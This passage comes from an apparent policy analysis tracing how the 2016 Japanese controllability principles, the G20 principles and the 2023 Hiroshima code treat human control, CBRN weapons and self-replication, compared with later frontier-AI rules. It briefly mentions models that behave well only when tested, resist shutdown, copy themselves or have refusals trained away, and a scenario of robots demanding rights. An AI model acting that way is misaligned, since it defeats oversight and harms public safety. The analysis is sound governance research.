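Two of the 20 are classed as loss of control. In one, someone hijacks a robot's basic software or sends it a false update, and the robot behaves in ways its owner did not expect. The panel thought this was unlikely but would be very harmful, and that it could happen at the first of the panel's four stages. The suggested response was to disconnect the robot from the network, stop it and restore it. In the other, a self-driving car fails in the 2020s and the person behind the wheel cannot take over, perhaps because he has lost the skill from lack of practice. The panel rated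 both likelihood and harm as medium.

The scenario closest to a machine rebellion appears under risks to democracy. In it, "stray robots" that people have thrown away band together and demand political rights. The panel placed this in the fourth stage and considered it unlikely, but rated the possible harm as large. It suggested registering robots so that none became strays, and restricting in advance the development of AI that might rebel against humans. This restriction would be much stronger than anything in the eight principles, but the panel suggested it only for this rather fanciful case and did not make it a general rule for developers.

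Other scenarios are more domestic. In one, an elderly owner falls ill from shock when her robot dog stops singing because the company that provided the songs has gone bankrupt. In another, a friendly-looking humanoid robot collects the money for a telephone fraud. No scenario involves AI helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The highest rating for harm is "large", which applies to both a paralysed traffic system and the robot uprising. The method could help an official decide which robots needed security updates, but it could not distinguish a catastrophe from a very bad accident.

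In April the panel had expected loss of control only at the fourth stage. After the exercise, it concluded that small, local losses of control could come much earlier and needed a prompt response. It also warned that a failure in one robot could spread through the network to others. This made the concern more practical and urgent, but it also shifted attention from humanity losing control of AI to an owner losing control of a machine, both of which were covered by the term "controllability".

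In its growth strategy of 2 June 2016, the Japanese cabinet promised to promote international discussion of principles for AI developers and gave transparency and controllability as examples of what they should cover. According to the panel, the White House had announced a review of AI's benefits and risks on 3 May, three days after the Takamatsu meeting ended, and planned a workshop on safety and control for late June. Japan was ahead in raising the subject with other governments, but it had borrowed many of the ideas from researchers in Britain and the United States.

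### A softer duty in 2017

In July 2017, a new expert group at the ministry finished turning the eight principles into draft guidelines. It added a ninth principle, collaboration, under which developers should consider whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. According to Tsuchiya's 2018 presentation, the group placed collaboration first and described it as a way to promote the benefits of AI. Controllability remained among the principles for reducing risk.

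Under the draft, however, developers only had to "pay attention to" controllability, whereas the 2016 principle was to ensure it. Transparency and security were weakened in the same way. More demanding advice may have remained in the draft's comments on the principles, so the change of verb shows only that the duties stated in the principles themselves became lighter. This fits the group's stated wish to avoid an excessive burden on developers.

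The safety principle now covered property as well as life and body, but it was now limited to harm that AI systems cause "through actuators or other devices". An actuator is a part that turns a signal into movement, such as the motor in a robot's arm. This wording covers a factory robot that crushes a worker's hand, but probably not a program that explains how to make a nerve gas, since the program moves nothing and a person carries out the instructions. The 2016 wording did not exclude such a case.

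The group's work on risk also concentrated on everyday uses. It studied what AI might do in disaster response, transport, health, education, farming, lending and several other fields, mainly from the point of view of users. This was a sensible way to prepare for the systems that companies were about to sell, but it would not have drawn much attention to dangers that come from a system's general abilities rather than from its assigned task.

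The draft was meant for discussion in the G7 and the OECD. G7 ministers meeting in Turin that September described human-centred AI as a source of growth and new ideas for the digital economy, and agreed that they needed to share more information about the opportunities and challenges. In the passages Tsuchiya quotes, they did not take up controllability, even in its softer form.

### The G20 AI Principles of 2019

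The G20 AI Principles, written mainly at the OECD, are the first of these texts that a wide group of governments endorsed. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under the safety principle, which uses the OECD's wording, AI systems should function appropriately and "not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions.

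The principle improves on the Japanese drafts in some ways. It covers the whole life of a system, including misuse that a developer could foresee. It also asks those who build and run AI to manage risks continuously and to keep track of data and decisions so that others can find out what went wrong. It does not limit harm to that caused by moving parts. A government that later wanted to apply the principle to AI-assisted weapons could have argued that such misuse was foreseeable.

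However, the principles do not mention weapons, attacks on essential services such as electricity, or systems that people can no longer stop. They list privacy, digital security, safety and bias as risks to manage, but have no separate category for harm that is irreversible or that kills very many people. The word "unreasonable" also leaves developers to decide how much risk a system's benefits can justify.

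Human control remains only as an example under human-centred values, where the text calls for suitable safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". In this context, the phrase most naturally refers to decisions about individuals. For instance, if a bank's program rejects a loan application, an employee should be able to review the decision. The phrase could also cover an emergency stop, but it does not require one.

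| Text | Who stood behind it | Human control | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu proposal, April 2016 | Japan | Ensure controllability by humans | Consider danger to life and body |
| Draft guidelines, July 2017 | A Japanese expert group | Pay attention to controllability | Consider harm to life, body or property through devices |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | OECD members and a few other countries | Human determination, as an example of a safeguard | No unreasonable safety risk |
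| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | The G20, including China, India and Russia | Same as the OECD | Same as the OECD |

### Whether more signatories meant weaker texts

Over the three years, the language on control became weaker and more countries supported it, but these changes happened at different times. The first weakening, from ensuring controllability to paying attention to it, took place inside Japan, before any other government had to agree to the text. The range of signatories grew most between May and June 2019, when the principles passed from the OECD to the G20. The safety wording did not change then, so the addition of China and Russia does not seem to have weakened it.

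Japan may still have softened the 2017 draft because it hoped other countries would accept it. The draft was meant for international discussion from the start, and a principle that alarmed companies or foreign ministries would have been harder to promote. Japan may equally have wanted to avoid burdening developers, and that explanation is better documented. Either way, Japan was responsible for the change, not the countries that signed later texts.

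The OECD experts' list had no separate principle for control, unlike the Japanese draft. Nothing shows that the experts started from that draft, so the omission may not have been a deletion. They may have thought that robustness and human determination already covered control. Japan could have proposed adding a control principle as chair of the G20, but the G20 did not adopt one. If Japan never proposed it, that was probably because reopening a text that most of the larger economies had just accepted would have endangered the first G20 agreement on AI principles.

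This history partly supports the view that Japan helped, since it raised human control at the G7 when the other delegations were talking about broadband, but it does not show that Japan pushed for the idea. The claim that the idea was diluted is also partly right, because Japan's own experts weakened an earlier, firmer version. But that version was a sentence in a handout, and no government had ever been ready to enforce it.

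### What the drafters could have known

The 2016 proposals understandably left out AI-assisted weapons. The most striking AI system that spring was AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and no program could have guided a novice through a laboratory procedure. The panel reported forecasts that robots and sensors would help with household chores by about 2018 and that AI able to hold a natural conversation would appear around 2030. In fact, ChatGPT could hold such a conversation in 2022, while most people still do their own chores. Someone who expected capable robots long before fluent language models would naturally worry about the physical dangers of machines.

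By 2019 there was slightly more evidence that AI could be dangerous. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs, and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. But the main worry was fake news and spam, and GPT-2 was far too unreliable to help anyone make a weapon. A government would have needed unusual foresight to name biological weapons in an AI text that year.

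For loss of control, by contrast, a clause asking developers to make sure that people could stop or override their systems would have been reasonable in 2019. Japan's experts had cited the main book on the subject and listed possible remedies in 2016. The panel had also found that ordinary robots might need a stop switch within a few years, so the case for one did not depend on believing that superintelligence was near. The OECD added such a clause in 2024.

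## What the 2023 Hiroshima code says about severe risks, and where the text came from

The Hiroshima code of October 2023 mentions biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves, none of which appears in the Takamatsu proposal or the G20 AI Principles. Much of the new wording closely follows a list that the White House published in July 2023. Because the public record of the negotiations is limited, it is easier to identify what the G7 borrowed than which government wanted it.

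### Two texts with the same headings

On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued a set of principles and a code together. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains 11 principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats them as 11 actions, with more detail. Only the code lists the severe risks. The principles state that developers should test for risks and should not help terrorists, but they do not mention biological weapons or self-copying models.

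Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain that the wider framework G7 ministers settled that December includes both documents and a version of the principles for everyone who works with AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extends the same 11 principles beyond developers, as far as they suit each organisation's role. This version has the widest audience but does not include the list, which is reasonable because a school that uses a chatbot cannot test whether the chatbot would help someone make nerve gas.

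The G7 leaders' announcement, *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), was also general. The leaders called on developers to commit to applying the code and promised to review and update it as the technology changed. They wanted to protect individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values, but did not mention weapons. They also looked forward to Britain's AI Safety Summit, which began two days later.

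### Testing under Action 1

Most of what the code contains on severe risk is in Action 1, which covers testing. A developer that followed it would take these steps:

1. Look for risks at every stage of a model's life, using its own testers and independent outsiders.
2. Combine several methods, including red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model do harm.
3. Run the tests in a secure environment and at several points in development, above all before release.
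4. Remove or reduce the problems that the tests reveal, so that the model does not pose "unreasonable risks".
5. Keep a record of the data, processes and decisions behind the model, and update its technical documents regularly.

Suppose red-teamers find that a new model gives good advice on keeping a dangerous virus alive in storage. The developer might train the model to refuse such questions, add a filter that blocks the answers, and ask the red-teamers to try again. It would also record what it found and changed so that an outside expert could check the work later.

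Under Action 2, the developer should keep watching for misuse and new weaknesses after releasing a model. It might offer prizes to outsiders who report problems. Monitoring after release matters for severe risks because users often find ways around a model's safeguards that testers missed.

Only the fourth step sets a standard for the result. The phrase "unreasonable risks" nearly matches the OECD's 2019 wording and leaves developers just as much discretion.

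### The seven risks

Developers "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk when they design and run these tests. The first listed is that AI could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including for non-state actors such as terrorist groups. A developer might test this by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory problem and letting only one group use the model, though the code does not recommend any particular test.

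The second risk is that a model might have offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, exploiting them or helping someone run an attack. The code notes that these abilities can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to the hospital's engineers as it is to a blackmailer, so a developer cannot solve the problem simply by removing the ability.

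The third group is risks to health and safety, including those that arise when AI systems interact with one another or use tools, for example by controlling physical machinery or interfering with critical infrastructure. The Japanese expert panel of 2016 had also worried about AI systems interacting on a network. But the code's clause comes mostly from the White House list, so the resemblance is not evidence that Japan wrote it.

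The fourth risk, and the item closest to loss of control, is that models copy themselves or train other models. A model that has copied itself to rented computers in several countries would be much harder to switch off, and a model that trains another might pass on faults that no person has looked for.

The fifth and sixth risks are of a different kind. The fifth covers harm to society and individuals, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, and the sixth covers threats to democracy and human rights, such as disinformation. Both include privacy, perhaps because more than one government asked for it.

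The last item is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". For instance, a fault in software that balances an electricity grid might cut power to a city's water pumps, which could force its hospitals to close. This is the only risk on the list that the drafters defined by the size of the harm, and a city is a low upper limit for a catastrophe. A pandemic started with AI's help would be far larger, though it would fall under the item on weapons.

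The code does not rank the seven risks. It says developers should address them all, "in particular systemic risks", but does not define a systemic risk. A company with a small testing team therefore gets no guidance on whether to test first for biological weapons risks or for bias in hiring. Its customers are unlikely to complain about biological weapons, so in practice it would probably work on the problems they do raise.

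### Incidents, model weights and research

Other actions are also relevant to severe risk. Action 4 covers sharing information among developers, governments, researchers and civil society. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities (whether or not the developer intended them) and attempts to get around safeguards. If one company found prompts that made its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it could warn its competitors, whose models might have the same weakness.

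The G7 set no deadline for such a warning and named no body to receive it. Companies are to share information with public authorities "as appropriate" and to protect intellectual property when they do. A company could therefore easily find a reason not to disclose an embarrassing failure.

Action 6, on security, is more specific. It covers the protection of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals a powerful model's weights can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Under Action 6, developers should store the weights in a secure environment, limit access to them and have a programme for detecting employees who might leak them. But the code does not specify which attackers these measures should be able to stop, and protection against a foreign intelligence service costs much more than protection against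 a disgruntled engineer.

Under Action 8, developers should prioritize research on reducing "societal, safety and security risks". The heading is broad enough to cover work on weapons or loss of control, but most of the examples concern democratic values, human rights, children, intellectual property, bias, disinformation and the climate. A shorter passage at the end of Action 1 is more relevant to severe risk. It encourages research on making models robust against misuse and on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers).

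The code also promotes AI. Under Action 9, developers should "prioritize" building advanced AI for the world's greatest challenges, especially the climate crisis, global health and education. Japan's later emphasis on the benefits of AI therefore reflects an aim that was already in the 2023 code. That aim can conflict with safety, because a model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone make a virus more infectious. Actions 8 and 9 would both apply to that model, and the code contains no rule for deciding between them.

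### What the code leaves open

The words "as appropriate" qualify all seven risks on the list. This is sensible for a model that only translates restaurant menus, since its developer has no reason to test whether it can help with radiological weapons. But the developer of a frontier model can also decide that a test is not appropriate, and the code gives nobody the power to overrule that decision.

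The code sets no capability thresholds. If a company's tests showed that its new model doubled the number of novices who complete a difficult step in making a nerve agent, the company should, under Action 1, take suitable measures to reduce the danger. But the G7 named no test result at which a company must hold a model back, and it did not ask companies to choose one themselves.

Action 3 comes closest to such a rule. Under it, developers should publish the results of red-teaming that assesses whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage". This implies that some models might not be fit, but the code does not define what would make a model unfit, and a company could publish worrying results and still release the model.

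The G7 could have asked each developer to set its own threshold for dangerous abilities and explain it, as later codes would, without any agreement on the science. Leaving out a common threshold is easier to defend, because nobody had reliable tests for such abilities in 2023, and eight negotiating parties could hardly have agreed in a few months on a number that nobody knew how to measure.

The list does not include loss of control as a risk in its own right. Self-replication is one way it might happen, but a model might also behave well whenever it detected that it was being tested, or keep its operators from shutting it down on the computer where it already ran. A conscientious developer could test for these under the code's general reference to "other risks, whether accidental or intentional", but one that worked only through the list could miss them. Japan had made human control a separate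 principle in 2016, so it is odd that a text Japanese officials steered seven years later has no equivalent.

The preamble contains the strongest language in the document. It says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that weaken democracy, help terrorists, encourage criminals or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls these "not acceptable". On its own, this passage looks like a ban on dangerous AI.

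However, the preamble provides no test for a substantial risk and does not name anyone to apply one. Almost any capable model will occasionally help a criminal. If a chemistry model helped thousands of students and one poisoner, readers could reasonably disagree about whether its release was acceptable. The sentence would rule out much of the industry if read strictly, and very little that was not already a crime if read loosely. A government might later turn the attitude it expresses into a rule, but a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release a model.

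### Comparison with the White House commitments

In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the American government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight of them. The first is to test new models, and it lists five risks that testers would consider. The Hiroshima list has the same five in the same order, followed by two more.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
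|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber capabilities that can "aid" attacks | "Offensive" cyber capabilities that can "enable" attacks |
| Interaction and tool use | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
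| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of the law, including privacy law |
| Threats to democracy | Not on the list | Disinformation and harm to privacy |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | Harm to as much as a city, a field of activity or a community |
| Attention due | "significant attention" | "attention", "as appropriate" |

The code is clearly based on the American text. Both documents contain the same caveat about defensive uses of cyber capabilities. In the item on weapons, the code has "design acquisition" where the White House text lists "design" and "acquisition" separately, apparently because a comma was lost in editing.

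The borrowing goes well beyond the list. Each of the eight American commitments has a counterpart among the 11 actions. Both documents include a "robust insider threat detection program" and suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. The code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", a phrase that fits the White House document much better, since the G7 describes the code as voluntary guidance and companies did not sign it. Only Actions 5 (risk management), 10 (technical standards) and 11 (data) have no corresponding American commitment, though the White House text mentions technical standards in its details.

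Some of the additions are substantial. Interference with critical infrastructure includes attacks on electricity or water supplies that could kill people without any robot or weapon. The reference to models that train other models covers one way AI development might move beyond human supervision. The reference to chain reactions covers accidents that spread from one system to the next, even if no single failure looks dangerous by itself.

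Adding nuclear weapons probably changed less, because the main obstacle to building one is getting the fissile material. Japan may have asked for this addition because of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, after which the process is named. It may also have asked for the mention of non-state actors, because members of a religious group killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. This is a guess, since any of the other governments could have asked for the same words, and "CBRN" was already a standard term among security officials.

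The change in the last row of the table weakens the commitment. In the American text, companies promised to give the listed risks "significant attention" when designing their testing, while the code lets organisations decide how much attention is appropriate. The negotiators may have added this qualification because the code applies to a wider range of organisations, including universities, which might have no reason to test for every danger. But they could still have kept the firmer wording for the most capable models.

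The Hiroshima code and the White House text also differ on what companies should publish. The White House text includes safety evaluations "in areas such as dangerous capabilities", as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. The corresponding passage in the Hiroshima code's action on public reports covers safety, security, societal risks and human rights, but not dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities appear only under Action 4, which is mainly about sharing information with other organisations.

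The G7 made the American commitments less exact but applied them more widely. The American commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the testing promise concerned major public releases. The code covers existing advanced systems and every stage of their development and use. It also explicitly calls for independent external testing, while the companies had promised external red-teaming that drew on independent experts.

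The G7 made the wording on benefits firmer. The American companies had promised to "develop and deploy" frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges, while the code asks developers to "prioritize" such work. But the G7 also widened the research commitment, which had mainly concerned societal risks in the American version, to include safety and security, so the changes do not consistently favor promotion over safety.

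### What worried the G7 governments in June 2023

A G7 working group first met on 31 May 2023, according to 上河辺 (2023), *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a report for the Japanese digital-economy institute JIPDEC. Japan began by sending the members a questionnaire in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the results as a snapshot of trends in the first half of that year.

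Every government that answered named disinformation and the manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, and most named threats to privacy and intellectual property infringement. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) later summarised these as the major threats that G7 members saw in the near term. All G7 members also saw higher productivity, innovation and solutions to global problems as some of AI's greatest opportunities.

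Canada's privacy commissioner told Canadian parliamentarians in October 2023 that the ministers had ranked disinformation as their top concern and privacy third (openparliament.ca, 2023). Other testimony on openparliament.ca lists copyright and bias among the top risks and mentions bias after privacy. If that order is right, weapons and loss of control ranked fifth at best.

The ministers' own summary supports the same conclusion. When the G7 digital ministers (2023) met by video on 7 September, they listed six main areas of concern from the OECD's report. Security and safety came last, after transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and fairness, though the ministers did not present the list as a ranking. "Security and safety" might include weapons, but they did not mention weapons by name.

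The survey probably understates how much governments as a whole cared about severe risks. Japan asked about generative AI, whose most visible product in the spring of 2023 was convincing fake text and pictures. The respondents worked on digital policy. Telecommunications officials will naturally think of fake videos before biological weapons, while a defence ministry might have answered differently.

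Even so, the survey matters to the case for Japan's influence. Japan chose to start from the members' shared concerns, and disinformation was the easiest to agree on. The ministers followed that lead when they planned joint projects in September. They gave research on detecting AI-generated disinformation as an example and welcomed a competition on trust in generative AI. A code based only on this survey would probably have contained much about labelling AI-generated images and little about biological weapons, so the severe risks almost certainly came from elsewhere.

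### How the list entered the code

By September the White House commitments had shaped the outline of the G7 text. The ministers' statement lists ten possible principles for developers. Eight match the eight commitments, in a different order, and the other two concern risk management and technical standards. The ministers said they would continue to consider intellectual property and data protection, which became the eleventh principle.

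The G7 ministers adopted the structure of the American document but, at that stage, left its examples of danger, including biological weapons, out of their public text. The first commitment to the White House had included testing for misuse and "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The ministers' version was to take suitable safety measures and "consider societal risks" before release.

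In October, Japan's Cabinet Office published the next version, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. It has all 11 principles but still no list of severe risks. In two places, though, it is firmer than the texts the leaders welcomed at the end of the month.

The more important of these is the principle on data. In the draft, developers should put safeguards on training data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". For example, a company might leave out scientific papers on making viruses spread more easily, so that the model never learned the details. In the final principles and the code, the passage deals with data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property, and no longer mentions harmful capabilities. This was a real loss, because removing dangerous material before training is one of the few precautions that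 would still work after a thief had stolen the weights.

The other change is in the passage on what is "not acceptable". The draft ruled out advanced AI systems that "violate human rights" or "enable criminal misuse". The final texts drop the first phrase but still refer to substantial risks to human rights. The principles keep "enable", but the code uses "promote", which is much narrower because a company can enable crime through carelessness but would normally have to intend to promote it. The final wording also rules out developing AI "in ways that" cause harm, whereas the draft ruled out the systems themselves.

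The negotiators strengthened the draft by adding evaluation reports to the information that developers should share, and datasets to the things they should protect from theft. They also weakened it by adding "where feasible" to the passage on managing risk and "where technically feasible" to the one on watermarking. These edits look like ordinary compromises between members who wanted more detail and others who wanted fewer promises that companies could not keep.

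The public probably had little influence on the final principles. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, Japan invited comments on the draft from 24 October to 5 November. The G7 issued the final principles on 30 October, so comments sent in the last six days came too late to change them. Comments could still have helped with the wider framework in December.

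In October, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research organisation, sent the European Commission four recommendations for Europe's own consultation. They included sorting AI uses by risk, as in the EU's AI Act, and limiting firm obligations to the riskiest uses. CERRE's report *Generative AI* (Malgieri and Kamath, 2023) describes a split between people in the technology industry who warned of "existential risk" and scholars and activists who stressed immediate harm to democracy and human rights. The Hiroshima list contains both kinds of concern, which may be one reason it does not rank its items by importance.

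Malgieri and Kamath also state, unusually directly, that the G7 developed both the Hiroshima principles and the code "based on EU and US drafts". They give no source and mention this only in passing, in a sentence about the term "foundation model", but it fits the other evidence. The White House document itself included a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct", and the match between the two lists shows that at least one government brought the American wording into the negotiations.

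The United States also had reason to use the G7, because it has traditionally preferred to work on AI through groups of like-minded democracies, including the G7 and the OECD (*Securing the Future of GenAI*, 2024). The same paper quotes a November 2023 statement in which the American developer Anthropic supported the code and planned to use it "alongside the White House Commitments". The G7 code would have required few new tests from a company that had already made those commitments.

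None of this proves that American officials proposed the list of severe risks. Britain was preparing a summit on these same dangers and might have wanted the list as much as the United States did. Japan's negotiators could have suggested using the American text because it was the quickest way to finish by the end of the year. All the members may also have agreed early on to keep the principles short and put the details in the code, in which case nobody had to fight for the list.

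The evidence favours some accounts over others. The wording on severe risk has a clear American source, and no published draft links any part of it to Japan, which supports the view that Japan mostly passed on what others had decided. Supporters of the view that Japan helped can point to the additions on infrastructure, chain reactions and models that train other models, which the G7 agreed under Japan's chairmanship. The best evidence for the dilution view is that a sentence on harmful training data was removed in the last days before the leaders' announcement. The drafts do not show which government objected to it, and Japan had been willing to publish it.

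### Severe risks in the texts of 2016, 2019 and 2023

The Hiroshima code names far more of the severe risks than the earlier texts do. The exception is human control. Both earlier texts refer to it, while the code mentions only particular behaviours, such as self-replication, that might lead to its loss. None of the three texts requires a developer to stop.

| Severe risk | Takamatsu proposal, 2016 | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Hiroshima code, 2023 |
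|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Cyberattacks with AI's help | Not named; covers only the security of AI systems themselves | Not named; lists digital security in general | Named |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Self-replication or training other models | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Chain reactions affecting a city or community | Not named | Not named | Named |
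| Loss of control | Not named, but humans should be able to control the system | Not named; human determination is an example of a safeguard | Not named, apart from self-replication and training other models |

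## How the Hiroshima code compares with other frontier-risk rules

Within two years of the Hiroshima code, governments and companies produced four other major texts on the dangers of frontier AI: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI of July 2025, and SB 53, a law that California's governor signed in September 2025. The last three go further than the Hiroshima code on whether a developer may release a dangerous model. The EU also copied the Hiroshima code's list of risks into the AI Act almost word for word, which is the best evidence that the Hiroshima code contributed to firmer rules.

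### What each text requires

| | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary G7 guidance | Declaration by governments | Promises by companies | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | State law |
| Severe risks named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, interference with infrastructure, self-replication, chain reactions | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Severe risks", with no list | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
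| Capability thresholds | None | None | Each company sets its own | Each company sets measurable tiers | Each company sets its own |
| Duty to stop | None, apart from a general clause | None | If safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Unless the risk is acceptable | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
| Outside checking | Recommended | Not specified | "As appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
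| Incident reporting | Encouraged, no deadline | None | No specific duty | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Penalties | None | None | None | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Status | Voluntary; new questionnaire since May 2026 | Political statement | Voluntary; 12 companies had published frameworks by 2025 | EU can enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

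The Bletchley Declaration has the widest support and requires the least of developers. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU endorsed it at Britain's AI Safety Summit, two days after the G7 issued its code. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". It gives developers a strong responsibility for safety but no specific duties. Its endorsers mostly committed to studying the risks together and developing national policies.

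Every G7 member, including Japan, supported the declaration, so the Hiroshima code is unlikely to have left out loss of control because one of them refused to mention it. A more likely reason is that the digital officials who negotiated the code had started from generative AI and disinformation.

The Seoul commitments came from the companies themselves. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of policy documents, lists 16 signatories from North America, Europe, the Gulf, South Korea and China. None was Japanese. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to:

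1. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and give examples.
2. Check whether its models had crossed them or were getting close.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so.

The companies were to publish frameworks explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and low scores are to be expected in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%,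 so most could have promised much more without inventing anything.

The EU code of practice is also voluntary, but companies use it to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Its part on severe risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who drafted it expected this group to include 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

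Under the chapter, a company must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four risks in the table, including at least one tier beyond what the model can do. It must also allow a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around its safeguards. The company must at least protect its models against dishonest insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Hiroshima code also covers insider threats, but it does not specify what kind of outside attacker to defend against.

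CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed the code. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it may demand documents, test a model, require safeguards or impose a fine, and in serious cases it may request that a company withdraw the model. The Office's capacity may limit enforcement. When the drafters finished in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit technical experts much faster.

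SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Several of these duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

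California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU rules but not California's. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

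### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a large American developer has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Before releasing a new model, it runs a trial with people who have no training in biology. Those who use the model complete several difficult steps in preparing a dangerous virus far more often than those who have only a search engine.

Companies have already faced a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The practical questions are therefore usually whether the safeguards are good enough for release and who decides this.

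Under the Hiroshima code, the developer should reduce the danger, document what it did and describe its tests in a public report. It should share the result with public authorities "as appropriate", but the G7 did not specify which authorities or how soon. The developer may release the model once it considers the remaining risk reasonable. The preamble has a clause against facilitating terrorism, but nobody can enforce it, so it would not prevent the release.

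The Bletchley Declaration would add little. In it, governments encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, which gives the developer a reason to tell someone about the test but doesn't oblige it to. Only governments endorsed the declaration, so the developer could release the model without breaking any promise of its own.

Under the Seoul commitments, what the company must do depends on where it has set its threshold. If the threshold is real help to a novice, the company must add safeguards that bring the risk back below it, or withhold the model. If the threshold is help with the whole process, help with several steps might not count.

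Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition, and that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. Our developer might therefore argue that a rival's model already gives novices the same help. It would have to explain publicly how it had applied its framework, unless doing so would increase the danger or reveal too many commercial secrets. It should give its home government the details it could not publish, but again only "as appropriate". Breaking its promise could damage its reputation but would not lead to a fine.

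**EU code of practice.** The developer has to take these steps:

1. Compare the result with its tiers for biological risk, including the safety margin.
2. Add safeguards and check that they withstand jailbreaks and attempts to train them away.
3. Bring in qualified outside evaluators, with enough access to test the model properly. It may go without them only if an early search finds nobody suitable, or if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process, which this model is not.
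4. Assess the risk again and go ahead only if it is acceptable.
5. Send the AI Office a report with its reasons, the test results and random samples of what the model produced.

The developer may then release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve it. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer sends a shorter one without delay. However, the Office could then examine the evidence, test the model itself and seek its withdrawal. The duty to stop also covers further development and the developer's own use of the model, so cancelling the public launch might not satisfy it.

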